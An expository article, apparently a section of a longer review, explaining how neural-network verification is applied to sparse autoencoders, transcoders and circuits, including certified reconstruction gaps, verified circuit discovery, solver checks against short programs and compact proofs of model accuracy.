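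The laboratory reports better interpretability and steering than with ordinary SAEs, both on models that process images and text and on image generators. The combination is useful because the SAE can find concepts that nobody listed, and the added units cover the ones the user needs. But the model stays frozen, so good detection and steering don't show that the unmodified model uses "striped" in the way the name suggests. Ordinary SAEs have the same limitation.

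## What has been formally proved about features and circuits?

Nearly all the evidence about features so far comes from running a network on a sample of inputs, which can miss an input for which the claim is false. Neural network verification aims for a certificate, a proof that a claim holds for every input in a stated set. Most work in the field is about whether small changes to an input can change a classifier's answer, but a few groups have now applied it to SAEs, transcoders and circuits. These proofs are about particular networks whose weights are known, whereas the theorems about when an SAE recovers the true features depend on assumptions about those features.

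### How a verifier bounds an output

For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest value of 2x₁ − x₂ is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. These two calculations show that the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges. A verifier does this for every neuron, layer by layer, and then checks whether the final range includes any output we want to rule out.

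Interval arithmetic can give very loose bounds. Suppose a model contains this neuron and its replacement contains an exact copy. Each output lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so interval arithmetic allows a difference of up to 0.6, although the true difference is always zero. We can avoid this by tracking where the uncertainty comes from. We can write x₁ as 0.5 + 0.1a and x₂ as 0.2 + 0.1b, where a and b can be any numbers from −1 to 1. Both copies then compute 0.8 + 0.2a − 0.1b, so their difference is exactly zero. Sets written in this form are called zonotopes.

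ReLU makes verification harder when its input z can be positive or negative. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2, so a verifier can replace it with z/2 plus an unknown error between 0 and 1/2. This replacement includes every true output, but it allows outputs from −1/2 to 1 when the real range is 0 to 1, and the overestimate grows over many layers.

Such a verifier is sound but incomplete, meaning that whatever it proves is true, but it can fail to prove some true statements. Exact methods exist for ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers for large networks usually use looser bounds.

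### The gap between a model and its replacement

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how much an SAE or transcoder can differ from the model it describes. For an SAE, they try to prove that, for every activation in a set, each entry of the reconstruction is within δ of the same entry in the original. For a transcoder, they compare its output with the MLP's. They treat the model's layer and its replacement as one network that outputs the difference, which avoids the problem described above with using two copies. The smallest δ that the verifier can prove is an upper limit on the largest difference over the set. An adversarial search looks for an activation with a large difference, and the difference it finds is a lower limit.

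Ladner and Althoff build the sets from sentences in Wikipedia articles. They pick a target word with many meanings, replace earlier words with synonyms, run the variants through the model and record the activation at the target word. Each set is the smallest box containing these activations, so each entry of the activation can take any value between the lowest and highest recorded for it.

Before proving anything, they searched each box for the activation whose 20 most active latents differed most from those of the original sentence. They measured overlap as the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in at least one. When one word was replaced by a synonym, the overlap for GPT-2's SAE fell to 0.27 at the worst layer, so roughly 8 or 9 of the 20 latents remained. When a language model paraphrased the sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about 2 latents. The overlap was higher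 for Gemma 2 2B's SAE, at 0.62 in its worst layer after one synonym.

These figures are for the worst point in a box, which need not be the activation of any real sentence. In the paper's main example, a request asks how "someone could culture a sample", and a search inside the box found an activation where all four latents related to biology are missing from the top eight. The example appears to show that replacing "someone" with "somebody" removes them, but we don't know whether the sentence with "somebody" actually loses those latents. The attacks by Li and colleagues are more direct evidence of fragility because they changed real tokens. Substituting a single synonym also changed the model's own prediction of the next token in 21% of cases, and a faithful SAE should reflect such changes.

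The certified gaps don't depend on finding a good attack. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier could typically prove that the SAE's error stayed below 1 in every entry. Rewording a sentence changed the model's own activations by similar amounts, so an error of that size is not negligible. In later layers, both the proved upper limit and the lower limit from the adversarial search rose, so a loose verifier can't explain the whole increase.

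The method also works on larger dictionaries, with looser results. The SAE for Llama 3.2 1B keeps the 32 largest of 131,072 latents, so the verifier must determine which latents could be among those 32 anywhere in the box. At layer 1, it couldn't do so for about 5,300 latents after one synonym swap, and for nearly the whole dictionary after a full paraphrase. The median gap after one synonym swap was between 0.055 and 0.225.

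### Training an SAE for the verifier

Ladner and Althoff then changed the SAE to make it easier to verify, without changing the model. Their verification-aware training passes boxes of activations through the SAE instead of single activations, and the loss penalises the size of the resulting set of errors. For GPT-2's layer 6 SAE, the δ that the verifier could prove fell by about 90%. The retrained SAE was also sparser, with about 14 active latents per input instead of 74.

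A second experiment used boxes of a fixed size, in which every entry of the activation could move by the same amount in either direction. The table shows the median δ that the verifier could prove.

| Allowed change per entry | Original SAE | After verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest boxes, retraining made the bound almost three times worse. The activation can hardly move within these boxes, so a large part of the bound is probably the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error. Ladner and Althoff say that retraining makes reconstruction of unchanged sentences slightly worse, but the change in the bound suggests a larger effect.

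Whether the same latents stay in the top 20 matters more to someone reading the labels. A latent is certain to stay there if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. By this rule, only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 provably stayed there throughout the box, and retraining helped only a little. The true number could be higher, because the rule assumes that all the competing latents can reach their highest values at once.

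### From one layer to the whole model

Each of these certificates covers a single layer. Ladner and Althoff plan to join them block by block, where a block is one attention layer and the MLP after it. The first box must contain every intended input, and the range proved for each block's output must fit inside the box used for the next block. For example, the neuron at the start of this section has outputs between 0.5 and 1.1, so its proof can be joined to one that verifies the next block for inputs from 0.4 to 1.2, but not to one that covers only 0.6 to 1.0.

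The boxes are currently too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. In the table above, making the box five times wider, from 0.1 to 0.5, makes the retrained SAE's bound about 190 times larger. Ladner and Althoff also suggest giving the verifier more time, or retraining blocks of the language model to be more robust. Retraining may work best, but the proof would then be about a different model.

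Until the blocks connect, every box after the first depends on which sentences the researchers ran. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and replacing one word with a synonym changes a from 0 to 1, while replacing another changes b from 0 to 1. The layer outputs 0 for the original sentence and for either replacement alone, so a box built from those three runs contains only 0. Making both replacements gives 1, which is outside the box.

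The certificates therefore cover every variant that Ladner and Althoff ran, but not every sentence with the same meaning. The boxes also contain activations that no sentence produces, which can make the bounds looser than necessary. The planned method would start from the word embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer. Drawing a box around the embeddings of each word's synonyms covers every combination of synonyms, but the proof then has to carry that set through all the layers.

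### A guarantee for average text

A weaker kind of guarantee is already possible for larger models. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions and measure how well the model still predicts text. They then bound the original model's average loss on new text by adding up:

- the loss with the reconstructions in place
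- the average change in loss that the reconstructions cause
- an allowance for latents that new text needs but the calibration text never used
- a margin for the limited size of the test sample.

The bound holds with high probability for text drawn from the same source, but does not cover the worst case. Neither the model nor the SAE needs retraining. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the bound was better than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, which is a very weak baseline for a language model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that the test loss alone gives a tighter bound on the model. They use the SAE in theirs to test whether it preserves enough information.

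In Llama-3-8B, later layers were easier to certify, whereas Ladner and Althoff's gaps grew with depth. The two results are compatible because Ladner and Althoff measured error in the activations, while the Llama-3-8B result is about harm to the predictions, and an error in a late layer has fewer layers left in which to grow.

### Circuits with a guarantee

The natural property to prove about a circuit is that it agrees with the full network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves two versions of this for image classifiers. In the first, the removed parts are fixed at zero, and the circuit's output scores must stay within a tolerance of the network's for every image in a small region around the chosen ones. In the second, the circuit must agree with the network on the chosen images themselves when the removed parts take any values they would have on some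 image in a continuous set. VPD tests a similar property by having an adversary choose what to remove, but failing to find a bad case doesn't prove that none exists.

To check either version, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. They start with the whole network and try to remove one part at a time, accepting a removal only if the verifier proves that the property still holds. For the first version of the property, the table compares this search with the same search using sampled images instead of the verifier.

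| Images | Robust circuits, sampled search | Average size, sampled search | Average size, verified search | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

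All the circuits from the verified search were robust because the search rejects any that aren't, so the more useful finding is that robustness required so few extra parts. Circuits found by setting removed parts to zero or to their average satisfied the second version of the property only 33–63% of the time. This supports the worry that pruning with fixed replacement values finds circuits that depend on those values.

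Hadad and colleagues used unaltered networks, but they chose architectures that researchers already use to test verifiers. Verifiers can't yet handle current language models, which are far larger than these networks. The sampled search took less than a second per circuit.

They also examine what it means for a circuit to be minimal. In their example, a network combines six parts with XOR, which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The inputs are x₁ and x₂:

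| Part | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| 6 | 0 |

The whole network returns x₂, and so do parts 1, 2 and 3 together. Removing any one of those three gives the wrong answer, so a search that removes one part at a time stops there, even though part 1 alone is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search never stops at a circuit that contains a smaller faithful one if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Requiring both versions of their property guarantees that this condition holds, given certain conditions on the input sets.

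Even then, the search can end with parts 2 and 4, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is also x₂. It can't remove either part, although part 1 alone would be a smaller circuit. To look for the smallest circuit, a slower algorithm finds small groups of parts whose removal breaks the network, then picks the smallest set of parts that includes at least one from every group.

### Checking a circuit against a program

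A circuit can match its network exactly and still be hard to understand. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) instead checks circuits against short, readable programs, such as "find the opening quote and choose the same type to close it". A solver, which is software that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, looks within a stated set of inputs for one on which the circuit and the program disagree. If it proves that there is none, they agree on the whole set.

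This worked directly for a tiny transformer with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task. In GPT-2 Small, ordinary circuit discovery didn't find a small circuit that was always right. A 17-edge circuit for closing quotes got 511 of 512 new prompts right. For a similar task with brackets, the circuit got all 512 right only when the search kept all 144 attention heads.

Somani therefore trained a GPT-2-sized model with attention and activation functions that suit a solver, then removed its normalisation with further training, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. He replaced two attention heads with programs that choose which token to read, and retrained only the weights that carry information through those heads. The final circuit has three edges, running from the token embeddings through the first MLP and one of the program heads to the output.

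For 1,280 listed prompts, Somani verified four properties:

- The circuit chooses the same quote as the reference program.
- Changing irrelevant content doesn't change the choice.
- Each edge is needed, since removing any one of them changes the answer on 640 prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every entry of the final activation moves by up to 0.01.

Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all the prompts would be enough to check its choices. The last property covers infinitely many activations, but without normalisation a short calculation is enough to check it. If the correct quote leads by 0.6, and the absolute differences between the two quotes' output weights add up to 40, changing every activation entry by ε can reduce the lead by at most 40ε. The choice is safe for any ε below 0.6/40 = 0.015. Across the actual prompts, the smallest such limit was about 0.01515.

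The proof covers only how the circuit, on its own, chooses between two kinds of quote. With both program heads removed, the full model still made 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correctly, because it already had another way to reach the answer. Somani doesn't claim that the original model used the three-edge circuit or that the new one works on other prompts. He kept a counterexample from outside the list to show where the guarantee ends.

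The solver can also show that an explanation is wrong, which may be more useful in practice. In another experiment, Somani used quote-tracking data from OpenAI's weight-sparse models and fitted a small ReLU network to stand in for the circuit. A candidate program agreed with every example used to select it. The solver then found a short input, a double quote between two exclamation marks, for which the program output a double quote and the network output a single one.

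### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Verification can also measure how good an explanation is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes a lot of computation. If we understand how the model works, we should need far fewer calculations to prove that it is accurate.

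The model's one attention head attends more to larger numbers, with attention growing by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. One proof uses the model's structure to show that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences. A shorter proof also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on each number's size, so it can treat many small numbers together.

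| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the fuller explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are the same in every row. The proved accuracy falls because a shorter proof has to use worst-case values for whatever it doesn't calculate. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts, which are 3 and −1 on half the inputs and −1 and 3 on the other half. The lead is always 2. But a proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for both being −1, which would make the lead −2, so it can't show that the model is ever right.

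Bounds on errors of this kind compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small random errors don't build up. If so, even a good explanation of a large network could give a useless bound.

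Gross and colleagues didn't alter the trained models but chose an unusually easy architecture, with one attention head and no MLPs, biases or normalisation. In this setting, the bounds reflect the quality of the explanation. Proofs of one type were tighter for models whose attention scores more closely fitted the pattern "larger numbers get more attention". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a model's mechanism.

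*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, much as two rotations combine into a third. For one network, a proof based on the paper's own explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on an earlier explanation could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%. The new explanation gave useful bounds on accuracy for most of the trained networks, but not all.

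Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate them from a crosscoder, an SAE that reconstructs several layers from one shared list of latents. The bound on the error at each layer is

K × (bound at the previous layer) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.1, the bound exceeds 100 after ten layers. For whole models, the resulting bounds are currently too loose to prove anything useful, though they are informative within a single MLP layer.

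Part of the new error arises because several latents affect the same neuron, so the proof can't treat them one at a time. In a small model trained on children's stories, the strongest latent at each neuron accounted for an average of only 30% of the total input from latents. Penalizing the other latents during crosscoder training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In one layer, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron then preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. As with Ladner and Althoff's SAEs, the training changes only the replacement, not the model itself.

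### Why the proofs don't cover labels

A proof about a latent does not show that its label is correct, because the proof identifies the latent by number. If somebody swapped the labels "pathogen" and "workplace" on two latents, every proof about those latents would still be valid. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly say that their certificate does not cover whether individual features are interpretable. In the SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 8,753 has the label "neurophysiological concepts". A proof that it stays in the top 20 for every paraphrase of a sentence would show that it is stable, but the label could still be wrong.

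Compact proofs come closest to testing an explanation, but they prove only a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A wrong explanation weakens that bound without making the proof invalid. Both proofs for the group-operation network are valid, even though one guarantees only 0% accuracy. Even a circuit that gives the right answer on every input can leave it unclear which explanation is correct. In the XOR example, part 1 alone does this, and so do parts 2 and 4 together, but "copies x₂" describes only part 1.

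Software can check a proof, as Lean did for the theorem by Nelson and colleagues and for parts of Ladner and Althoff's method. But somebody has to decide what to prove, and for a label that means defining the concept precisely. This is possible for "a double quote is open", because a short program can decide whether it is true of any text. Researchers could then try to prove that a latent is active exactly when the program returns "true". Nobody has such a program for "this text is about pathogens". A proof based on examples labelled by people would cover only those examples, and if another language model supplied the definition, the proof would show only that the latent matches that model's output.
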